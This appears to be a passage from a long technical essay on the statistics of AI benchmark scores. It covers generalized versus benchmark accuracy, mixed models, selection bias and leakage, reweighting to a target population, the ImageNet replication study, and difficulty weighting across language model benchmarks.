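Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST notes that this may be true of some pairs on GPQA-Diamond. Suppose a second model scores 77% on the same 200 questions, also with ten runs each and the same variances. The 3-point gap in benchmark accuracy is 2.9 standard errors, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. For generalized accuracy, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors if the two scores are independent.

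But the two scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. A draw with too many hard questions lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. If the two models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.5 points, and the gap is just over two standard errors. Comparing the models' separate intervals by eye can miss a real difference. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* avoids this by using the difference between the two models on each item.

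Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity for checking a published score, or for cases where only the benchmark's questions matter, as when a chatbot must know a fixed list of emergency procedures. Most people who read a leaderboard want to know how well a model would answer questions that aren't in the benchmark.

### The generalized linear mixed model

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam-style questions in several languages). They analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). AI evaluators seldom use GLMMs, but they are common elsewhere. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019) describes mixed models as a standard technique for data in which observations from the same group resemble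 each other.

For right-or-wrong answers, a GLMM in its simplest form is

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ + bⱼ, where bⱼ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i answers question j correctly, aᵢ is the model's ability, and bⱼ is the question's easiness, which is negative for hard questions. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

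The model is "linear" because it adds ability and easiness together. It is "generalized" because the outcome is right or wrong rather than a measurement such as a length. *Introduction to Generalized Linear Mixed-effects Models*, a statistics course, warns that ordinary linear models can't handle such outcomes without important compromises. They can predict an accuracy of 110%, for example, whereas any value of the log odds corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

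"Mixed" means that the equation has two kinds of term. The abilities are fixed numbers, one for each model in the comparison. The easiness values are random draws from a bell curve, and this is where the superpopulation comes in. The benchmark supplies 200 values of b, and the fitted curve stands in for all the others. A model's generalized accuracy is its success probability averaged over the curve:

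generalized accuracy = ∫ f(b) / (1 + e^−(aᵢ + b)) db

where f is the density of the normal distribution.

This average differs from accuracy on a question of average difficulty. If a model's ability is 2 and σ is 2, the model answers such a question correctly 88% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is 77.5%. The average is lower because accuracy can rise at most 12 points above 88% on easier questions but can fall much further on harder ones.

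The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In the equation above, easiness follows a bell curve, which a cluster of nearly impossible questions would violate. Each question is also equally hard for every model on the log-odds scale, which would not hold if one model had special training in chemistry. NIST says that the GLMM performs well when it is well specified, and that some of its assumptions can be checked once it is fitted.

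Like item response theory, a GLMM estimates how hard each question is for the tested models. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than the physics or biology questions. The question writers had labelled each question as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students or suitable for experts, but all three groups had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. The undergraduate group had the widest spread. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, giving extra points for "expert" questions would not have rewarded models for answering the questions that are hard for models.

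The split between B and W can show differences that the average score does not. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

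Suppose each task has 100 questions and ten runs, and B has the invented values of 0.12 for the tables and 0.03 for the fallacies. The total variance at 83% is about 0.141 in both cases. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is then 0.5 points for the tables and 1.1 for the fallacies. For generalized accuracy, the tables have the larger error, at 3.5 points compared with 2.0 for the fallacies. The table task needs more questions, and more runs would hardly help. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) splits variance on a larger scale, tracing the variation in leaderboard rankings of more than 4,000 models to its sources.

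### Which population the questions represent

All these intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the questions are a random sample. But benchmark questions aren't randomly sampled, because there is no list of all possible questions to draw from. People write them, others check them, and the authors discard those that seem ambiguous or too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab says authors often start from a convenience sample of existing data instead of a specification of the field, and frequently skip the expert review that would reveal gaps. A benchmark labelled "reasoning" might then contain only arithmetic word problems.

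The one fairly safe reading of "questions similar to those in the benchmark" is the questions that the same authors would have produced by the same procedure if they had kept going. An estimate of 80% with a standard error of 1.78 points is a reasonable forecast for a second edition of the benchmark, but a much weaker guide to performance on science questions in general, or on the questions scientists ask a chatbot.

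The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much selection can distort an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, presented an identity that holds exactly for any sample from a finite population, however people chose it:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ here is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between an item's outcome and whether the item is in the sample. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes the three factors as the defect in data quality, the scarcity of data and the inherent difficulty of the problem.

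Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions in some field, and a model would get 8,000 of them right. The true accuracy is 80% and σ is 0.4. The authors choose 200 questions with some preference for tricky ones, and the model gets 140 right, or 70%. The scarcity factor is √(9,800/200) = 7, so

−0.10 = ρ × 7 × 0.4, which gives ρ ≈ −0.036

A correlation this weak would be invisible on a scatter plot, yet it moves the score by 10 points. These 200 questions have an effective sample size of 16 by the formula in *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), so a random sample of 16 questions would typically be as accurate.

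The size of ρ can make the problem look more unusual than it is. The benchmark includes 60 of the 2,000 questions that the model gets wrong, or 3%, and 140 of the 8,000 that it gets right, or 1.75%. A question that the model gets wrong was only 1.7 times as likely to be included as one it gets right. This ratio is easier to think about than ρ when the superpopulation has no definite size. With a million possible questions and the same ratio, ρ would be ten times smaller, but the error would still be 10 points.

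Collecting more questions in the same way doesn't help unless the authors collect nearly the whole population. If the superpopulation is very large and the authors choose 2,000 questions with the same preference, the score stays near 70%, but the 95% interval shrinks from about ±6 points to about ±2. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. In surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. That reduced the effective sample size by 99.98%, to about 400, which implies some two million responses.

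Random sampling works because it makes ρ small. Under random sampling, ρ is typically on the order of 1/√N, according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for non-random samples. In the example, ρ would be about 0.01 and the error about 2.8 points, which is the ordinary standard error.

ρ can't be calculated from the sample alone, because it depends on the outcomes of the items left out. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes this point about surveys. Pollsters can later compare a poll with the election result. Benchmark developers have no equivalent result, but they could keep their rejected draft items and run models on them. This would measure the effect of the final selection, but not of earlier choices about what to draft.

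The error also differs between models, because ρ is a correlation with one particular model's outcomes. If question writers test their drafts on one model and discard the questions it gets right, they lower that model's score more than the scores of models that make different mistakes. Comparing these models is then unfair, even if their absolute scores don't matter.

### Clustered, scarce and leaked questions

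Many benchmarks contain several questions from the same source, such as questions about one text or coding tasks from one repository. Analyses often ignore this. For example, a guide from tidyverse, a collection of software for the statistical language R, treats the results for different questions as independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), on planning the precision of language-model evaluations, considers the number of sources as well as the number of questions.

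Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the loss. If each group has m questions, and the outcomes of two questions from the same group have correlation r, the variance is higher by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

Suppose the 200 questions consist of five questions on each of 40 texts, and r is 0.5. The factor is 3, so the 200 questions are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and the standard error from a single run rises from 2.83 to 4.9 points. Writing 15 more questions on each text would give 800 questions, equivalent to only 76 independent ones. Doubling the number of texts, with five questions on each, would give 400 questions, equivalent to 133 independent ones. An evaluator can account for this grouping in the GLMM by adding a random term for the text, provided the benchmark's authors recorded which questions share a text.

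Confidence intervals can be misleading when there are few questions, even if the questions are a properly random sample. The usual formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found these formulas acceptable for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but on small specialised benchmarks the error bars were usually far too narrow. They advise against using the formulas with fewer than a few hundred questions.

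If a model gets 28 of 30 questions right, the usual 95% interval runs from 84% to 102%. The Wilson interval, an alternative designed for proportions, runs from 79% to 98% and never goes above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend both Bayesian and non-Bayesian replacements and provide software for the Bayesian ones. All of these methods correct how the interval is calculated, but they don't remove any bias in how the questions were chosen.

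Leaked questions are worse, because a model's score on the questions asked is then no longer a reliable estimate of its score on those not asked. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 80 of the 200 questions and can solve 60% of any others. It gets 80 + 72 = 152 right, or 76%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 82%. On new questions it will score 60%, which is below that interval.

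When questions leak, being in the benchmark changes the outcome, whereas in Meng's election example the outcome influenced who ended up in the sample. Random sampling at the start doesn't prevent this, because even perfectly representative questions stop being representative of unseen ones after the model has seen them. Repeated runs won't reveal the problem either. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site, on which the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site. The scores and rankings barely change from run to run, even though they measure memory of the site's content.

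In July, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme that tries to prevent leaks by never showing the data to model developers. Outside organisations supply original datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. The initial tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) lists three tests and results from a single model at launch, with an eventual goal of hundreds of tasks and datasets.

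Keeping the tests secret addresses memorisation but not bias in how the tests are selected. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to integrate, which makes the collection another kind of convenience sample. NIST's *FAQs* acknowledge this and warn that results on the present tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new ones. NIST hopes that some generalization will become possible once there are many datasets.

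### Reweighting to a named target

An evaluator can name a target population and reweight the results to match it, rather than accept whatever mix of questions the benchmark contains. Hait did this for MMLU with three sets of subject weights. The ranking of the 15 models stayed the same, but the top five models' scores shifted by 2.1 to 3.3 points.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in each of the 57 subjects, so no choice of subject weights could reverse the order of these top two models. Different weights could still change the size of the lead, which was 9.82, 10.65 and 10.51 points under Hait's three weightings. The lead ranged from 0.3 points in one subject to 31.6 in another, and weights concentrated on a few subjects could put it almost anywhere in between. For the other models, the only evidence of a stable ranking is that three similar weightings gave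 the same order.

Choosing the target before testing can also reduce the number of tests needed. Hait simulated an evaluation that kept sampling questions until the results showed which of the two models was better. When the target weighted subjects by their number of items, sampling subjects in proportion to those weights took a median of 25,485 paired tests, compared with 33,085 when sampling all subjects equally.

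*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* reweighted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, so that every software repository counted equally. It compared all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions and required a clear winner to lead by at least 2 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Five pairs had a clear and stable winner, one pair's result depended on the weights, and the other 39 were too close to call. Two of the leading submissions, at 79.2% and 78.8%, were two tasks apart. Some of the 39 pairs may also be sensitive to the weights, because the procedure checks precision first. After a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

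Reweighting rests on an assumption called covariate shift, which combines two of the first section's six assumptions, likeness within strata and unchanged behaviour. Let z be the profile of an input, such as its subject, and let y be the outcome. If P is the distribution in the benchmark and Q the distribution in the target population, the assumption is

Q(z, y) = Q(z) × P(y | z)

In words, the mix of profiles may change, but not the success rate within a profile.

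Whether this assumption holds depends on what the profile includes. Suppose a model answers 85% of short legal questions correctly and 60% of long ones. In the benchmark, 90% of legal questions are short, so accuracy on law is 82.5%. In a law firm, only 30% are short, so accuracy is 67.5%. If the profile records only the subject, the assumption fails, and no change in the weight on law will fix it. If the profile also records length, the assumption holds, and reweighting gives the correct 67.5%. The questions may also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that scores 95% on medical questions from textbooks, although questions in a clinic are noisier and more ambiguous. Giving medicine more weight would only make the textbook questions count for more.

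More detailed profiles make the assumption more believable but leave fewer items in each cell, and some cells may be empty. For comparisons of several systems, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* requires every system to have results in every cell that has weight in the target. In a simulation designed to meet the assumptions, simple reweighting reduced the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 points. This shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but the simulation was not designed to show how often they are true in practice.

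*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, from August 2026, proposes a more precise estimator for use when expert grading is expensive. The evaluator has experts grade a random part of the question pool and collects cheap signals, such as an AI judge's ratings, for all of it. With a single signal, the estimate is

weighted score = Ȳ(graded) − β × (S̄(graded) − S̄(pool))

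where Ȳ is the average expert grade, S̄ is the average of the cheap signal, and all the averages use the deployment weights. Suppose the graded questions have a weighted accuracy of 80%, and the AI judge's weighted average rating is 0.75 on them but 0.72 on the whole pool. The graded questions were apparently a little easier than the rest. If β is 0.6, the estimate falls to 80% − 0.6 × 3 = 78.2%. A judge that is always too generous does no harm, because its bias appears in both averages and cancels out.

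The coefficient β controls only how much the correction helps. With the optimal β, the variance of the estimate falls by 45% if experts have graded a tenth of the pool and the signals explain half of the variance in the weighted outcomes. The theory assumes covariate shift and requires the exact deployment weights, which few operators know. The experiments on eight benchmarks tested a related estimator of accuracy by profile, and the deployment-weighted version remains theoretical.

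Weighted conformal prediction offers a limited guarantee about the next input. It produces a set of possible answers rather than a failure rate. The evaluator takes calibration items with known answers and measures how badly the system missed on each. Each item gets its importance weight, and so does the new input, whose miss is unknown and counts as infinitely large. For a 90% guarantee, the method finds the smallest miss for which misses of that size or smaller carry at least 90% of the total weight. The set contains every answer that, if correct, would make the system's miss on the new input no larger than that. If the calibration items are independent draws, covariate shift holds and the weights are correct, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer. That probability is an average over calibration samples and over all the inputs that might come next. If 95% of requests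 are routine and 5% are hard, coverage of 92% on the routine ones and 52% on the hard ones satisfies the guarantee. If the calibration items barely cover the new input's kind, its weight can exceed 10% of the total, and the set then includes every possible answer.

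## The ImageNet replication and its unnoticed difficulty weights

Few people check whether a benchmark score holds for new items made in the same way, because doing so requires repeating the original procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to measure progress in image recognition. Most classifiers scored about 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the originals.

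### Rebuilding the test set

The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, such as "African elephant". Its makers never released the labels for the official test images, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images. Recht and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the validation set.

The original team had downloaded photographs from the website Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps with 208,145 new candidates. They sorted Flickr's search results by upload date because the site's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and ticked those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each image.

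An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who tick it. A high value usually means the photograph shows the object plainly, while a low one can mean the object is confusing or the label is wrong. Selection frequency measures difficulty for people, but it also predicts classifiers' mistakes. In the main new test set, classifiers' accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images ticked by 40% to 60% of workers than on the whole set.

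The researchers mixed some of the original validation images into the grids, so the same workers judged old and new images. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%.

### One pool of candidates, three scores

From the same pool, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets of 10,000 images each, with ten images per class.

| Test set | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
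|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original images in each class | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest selection frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers also checked the images by hand and removed any with wrong labels. The three average scores still spanned almost 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and two small networks with similar accuracy.

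Each score is a weighted average of accuracy on easy, medium and hard candidates. The rule for admitting images determined the weights, so nobody chose them directly.

MatchedFrequency looked like the fair comparison. For each class, the researchers had sorted the original images into five bands by selection frequency and drawn new images in the same proportions. The new set's average selection frequency was slightly higher than the original's, so selection frequency did not seem to explain the 11.8-point drop.

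### Matching on a noisy measure

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. The share of ten workers who tick an image is only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would tick it. The errors average out to zero over repeated estimates for one image, but not across images selected based on their estimates.

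Suppose every image is either clear, meaning 90% of all workers would tick it, or ambiguous, meaning 60% would. Most images in the original set are clear because its makers already filtered it, while most in the candidate pool are ambiguous. Ten workers look at each image. The table gives the expected numbers.

| | Original set | Candidate pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 800 | 200 |
| Ambiguous images | 200 | 800 |
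| Clear images with exactly 8 ticks | 155 | 39 |
| Ambiguous images with exactly 8 ticks | 24 | 97 |
| Clear share of images with 8 ticks | 87% | 29% |

An original image with eight ticks is probably a clear one that by chance got slightly fewer ticks than usual, while a candidate with eight is probably an ambiguous one that got more than usual. If the researchers replace each original image with a candidate that has the same number of ticks, about 54% of the new set will be clear, compared with 80% of the original. A classifier that gets 85% of clear images and 55% of ambiguous ones right will score 79% on the original set and about 71% on the new one.

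The problem doesn't show up in the ticks used for matching, because they average 84% in both sets. With ten new workers, the original set would average 84% again, but the new set would average only about 76%. This is regression to the mean. If a group is selected for its high readings, its next readings tend to be lower because luck contributed to the first ones.

Engstrom and colleagues derived a formula for a simple case. They assumed that true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β in the pool, and α + 1 and β in ImageNet. Matching with n workers per image then gives

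new set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet mix + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × pool mix

If α and β are both 2, the new set keeps 29% of the pool's mix with ten workers and 9% with forty. Adding workers reduces the bias, but no finite number removes it.

### How much of the drop remained

To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed each new image, and each of a sample of the original ones, to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had scored slightly higher in the first study. Both averages were higher than before, perhaps because the researchers paid workers more and screened them. But the workers didn't know which set an image came from, so these changes are unlikely to have created the gap.

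The first study's data also show the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues matched images using five workers' ticks and checked the result against held-back ticks, the new set's average fell from 71% to 69%.

They then reweighted the new images to the original set's mix of selection frequencies:

corrected accuracy = ∫ (accuracy on new images with frequency s) × (density of original images at s) ds

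This is the weighted estimator from the first section, with selection frequency defining the strata. But nobody can observe the true s, so the estimate depends on how the analysis handles the noise.

| Method | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting by the 40 workers' raw frequencies | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
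| Fitted model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The jackknife leaves out one worker at a time and uses the changes in the result to estimate the remaining bias. The fitted model treats each image's ticks as coin tosses with an unknown probability and estimates how those probabilities are distributed. Under this model, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

I would not put much weight on the exact remainder. In the first study's data, the unfiltered candidates scored 20.8 points below the original images, and matching with five and ten workers reduced the gap to 14.0 and 12.2 points. The gap levels off at about 9 points when the simple formula is fitted to these three figures, and at about 4.7 when it is fitted to the corresponding figures from the second study (11.7, 8.5 and 7.3). Three figures are too few to test the formula, and Engstrom and colleagues expected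 the older data to support a larger correction than theirs. The true remainder could also be below 3.6 points, because some workers tick more readily than others, which adds noise that the fitted model leaves out.

### What the original scores meant

Chance can't explain the drop, because the 95% margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. The other explanations have different implications for the original scores.

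Years of tuning may have adapted the models to the 50,000 validation images, which would make the original scores too high even for new images of the same difficulty. Recht and colleagues argued against this because later models, which had more opportunity to adapt, should then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the original set came with 1.11 points on the new one. After Engstrom and colleagues' correction, the slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is still no sign that later gains were illusory, but the evidence against adaptation is weaker. Recht and colleagues conceded that tuning could also have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which would not change the slope.

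If selection frequency is the main cause, the original scores were accurate for the narrow set of photographs that most people readily match to the label, but much too high for unfiltered Flickr search results.

Changes in workers' standards may also have contributed. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the original images had satisfied two groups of workers several years apart, while the new ones had satisfied only the second group. If the groups' standards differed, the original scores came from images that had passed a stricter filter than the replication applied.

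The scoring rule may also explain the drop. Many photographs show several objects, but ImageNet accepts only one label for each. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 networks on the original and new test sets. The drop was roughly 6 to 14 points under the usual rule and 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct. Under a stricter metric, which checks whether a model finds all the valid labels, it was 0 to 6 points. The paper concludes that most of the drop comes from single-label scoring. If so, the usual scores understate the models' performance on both sets, and more so on the new one.

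I think that conclusion is too strong. A point on the strict metric isn't equivalent to a point of ordinary accuracy, so a smaller gap doesn't show what share of the original gap the labels explain. The effect of the labels probably also overlaps with that of selection frequency, since workers may be less likely to select an image when the named object is one of several. The two effects can't simply be added.

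Noisy matching doesn't explain every such drop either. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Two of them labelled the images themselves, so there were no selection frequencies to match, but accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points.

### Why the ranking survived

The order of the models hardly changed. Of the 67 that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet, 32 kept the same place on MatchedFrequency, and none moved more than five places. This is partly because their original scores ranged so widely, from 21% to 83%. Small leads were less reliable. One network went from 0.6 points behind a rival to 1.2 points ahead, and the top four all scored about 72% on the new images.

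Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how the level can shift while the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every score but can't change the order.

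Suppose σ is 1 and two classifiers score 80% and 60%. If μ rises by 0.5, their scores fall to about 69% and 46%, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to nearly 23. A slope slightly above 1 can therefore come from harder images alone, even if the better classifier has no special robustness to new data.

Like the simplest GLMM, the model assumes that the same items are hard for all classifiers. This is plausible here because most of the networks trained on the same images.

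### Newer models

More recent image models seem to lose less on the replicated set. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 79% on the original validation images and 72% on MatchedFrequency, where Recht and colleagues' fitted line would predict about 67.5%. Broader training data may have helped, but some models may also have trained on the replicated images, which have been public since 2019.

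The same study shows a danger in using models' failures to find hard images. It selected images from the replicated set that at least 50 of 66 other classifiers got wrong. The 36 models averaged 23% on these images, but 45% on those with verified labels. An evaluator who gives extra weight to items that most models fail may therefore be giving extra weight to labelling errors.

For current models that handle both images and text, even the ranking can depend on the mix of images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a study of ImageNet's labels, tested GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL on the original validation images. Scored against labels from an earlier correction project, GPT-5.4 led by 78.8% to 76.4% on images with one valid label, but Qwen3-VL led by 74.4% to 70.7% on images with several. Only 16% of the labelled images have several valid labels, so GPT-5.4 leads overall, 77.5% to 76.1%. If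 accuracy within each group stayed the same, Qwen3-VL would lead on any set where more than about 39% of the images had several valid labels.

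## Difficulty weights in 25 language model benchmarks

For ImageNet, the share of workers who selected an image served as a measure of its difficulty. Most language model benchmarks have no similar measure, and question writers' own difficulty labels can mislead, as NIST found with GPQA-Diamond. Anyone who wants to know how much of a score comes from easy questions must first identify those questions. Some developers use their own formula, while others estimate difficulty from the results of a panel of models.

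### Formulas chosen by developers

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessBench*, rate 3,392 problems about running mobile phone networks. They count the reasoning steps a problem needs, the different operations it involves (such as logarithms or unit conversions), and the fields of knowledge or tools it draws on. They scale each count to lie between 0 and 1 and combine the three:

difficulty = α × steps + β × operations + γ × fields

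The coefficients add up to 1 and differ between tasks. They are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for textbook problems, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for problems about allocating network capacity. An item with counts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.70 ("hard") with the textbook coefficients and 0.55 ("medium") with the network coefficients.

Within each of the three tasks, the index correlates at 0.58 to 0.67 with the share of models that fail an item, so it explains 34% to 45% of the variation. It does worse at comparing difficulty across tasks. The textbook problems have the lowest median difficulty, yet all seven systems in the study scored lowest on them. This comparison is rough because the tasks use different scoring rules. The index only sorts items into bands and does not affect the scores.

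KGHaluBench does adjust its scores for difficulty. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, pick random subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and ask a model for three facts about each. Their formula combines the obscurity of the subject with the complexity of the facts. They then scale the model's accuracy:

weighted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this test / average difficulty of all tests)

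This adjustment changes the scores very little. The published abstention and error rates are enough to approximate each model's unweighted accuracy, which is within about one point of the weighted figure for all 25 models. The average across models differs by only about 0.1 points. The effect is small because each test has 150 randomly generated questions, and random sets of that size are about equally hard. The formula corrects for chance differences in difficulty between tests, but still counts the questions within a test equally.

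Robertson and colleagues made another scoring choice that mattered far more, which was to give a model one point out of three when it declines to answer. GPT-5 mini declined half of the questions and earned about a third of its score that way.

### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates difficulty from results. In the one-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

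P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the same equation as NIST's simplest GLMM, with difficulty in place of easiness. A model with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 2, an 88% chance for an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for an item of difficulty 4.

Suppose three models with abilities of −2, 0 and 2 each try an item ten times, and 6 of the 30 attempts succeed. The estimated difficulty is the value of b for which the equation predicts 6 successes, which is about 2.1. A stronger panel with abilities of 0, 2 and 4 would succeed about 14.5 times on average. The main advantage of estimating difficulty over counting failures is that the estimate would still be 2.1, even though the failure rate would drop from 80% to 52%.

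As with the GLMM, this only works if the same items are hard for every model, so the choice of panel still matters. If no model in the panel ever solves an item, its difficulty could be 4, 8 or higher, and the estimate depends on the spread of difficulties the analyst assumed.

The one-parameter version also ignores which models succeed. If every model tries every item equally often, two items with the same number of successes get the same difficulty, even if only the strongest models solve one and only the weakest solve the other. The items end up in the same order as if the analyst had simply counted failures. (A correction for guessing on multiple-choice items can change this.)

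### The score as an average over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use these estimates to examine the weights hidden in ordinary benchmark scores. They rescale the difficulties in each benchmark so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1. If s(z) is a model's success rate on items of difficulty z, then

benchmark score = (1/n) × Σ s(zᵢ) = ∫ s(z) dν(z)

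where ν is the benchmark's difficulty mix, with a weight of 1/n at the difficulty of each item. Replacing ν with a target mix μ gives the score the model would get under that mix. This is the reweighting from the first section, with a continuous scale instead of strata.

Sun and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a benchmark is from a target. It is the least work needed to turn one arrangement of weights into the other, where work is the amount of weight moved times the distance it moves. Suppose a benchmark has 80% of its items at difficulty 0.2 and 20% at 0.8, while the target has 40% at 0.2 and 60% at 0.8. Matching the target requires moving 40% of the weight a distance of 0.6, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

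Suppose a new model scores 6 points lower than an old one on the easy items and 12 points higher on the hard ones. It trails by 2.4 points on the benchmark but leads by 4.8 under the target mix.

The first theorem limits how large such a shift can be:

|lead on the benchmark − lead under the target| ≤ L × Wasserstein distance

L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the difficulty scale, so moving a piece of weight a distance d can change the lead on that piece by at most L × d. In the example, the lead changes by 18 points over a distance of 0.6, so L is 0.3 and the limit is 0.3 × 0.24, or 7.2 points, which equals the actual shift. A lead of more than 7.2 points on the benchmark could not have been reversed.

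When nobody knows the right target, which is often, Sun and colleagues recommend a uniform one, which weights every part of the scale equally, as the most cautious choice. Suppose one model leads by 10 points on average over the scale, but nobody knows where it does better. It could be 80 points behind on the easier half and 100 ahead on the harder half. A target with 70% of its weight on the easier half would then put it 26 points behind, while a uniform target would still give it a lead of 10. They prove that only the uniform target guarantees the 10-point lead in the worst case.

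Their last theorem is about gaps between neighbouring items on the scale. Suppose training improves a model on only one stretch of the scale. If that stretch is no wider than the largest gap, it may contain no items, and then no statistical test can detect the improvement better than chance, however often the evaluator repeats the benchmark. A wider stretch must contain at least one item, and enough repeated runs on that item will reveal the improvement.

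### Results for 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues applied this to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other areas. For 21 of them, they ran 12 models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, 4 to 32 times on each item. The other four benchmarks are agentic, meaning the model must carry out a task in several steps, often with tools. For these, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models.

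Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from uniform, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
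| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

The distance doesn't show which way a benchmark leans. One made up mostly of easy items gets the same figure as its mirror image.

Large benchmarks also cross the 0.10 line more easily. If difficulties follow a bell curve, a larger set of items will include more extreme ones. The easiest and hardest items set the ends of the scale, so more extreme ones squeeze the rest towards the middle. Items spaced along the same bell curve would be about 0.07 from uniform for 30 items, 0.12 for 500 and 0.14 for 4,241. This may explain part of the result, since all ten benchmarks over the line have at least 164 items, while six of those under it have 50 or fewer.

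The pattern is the opposite for gaps, because a small benchmark can't cover the scale closely. Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer. HumanEval is one of the two exceptions.

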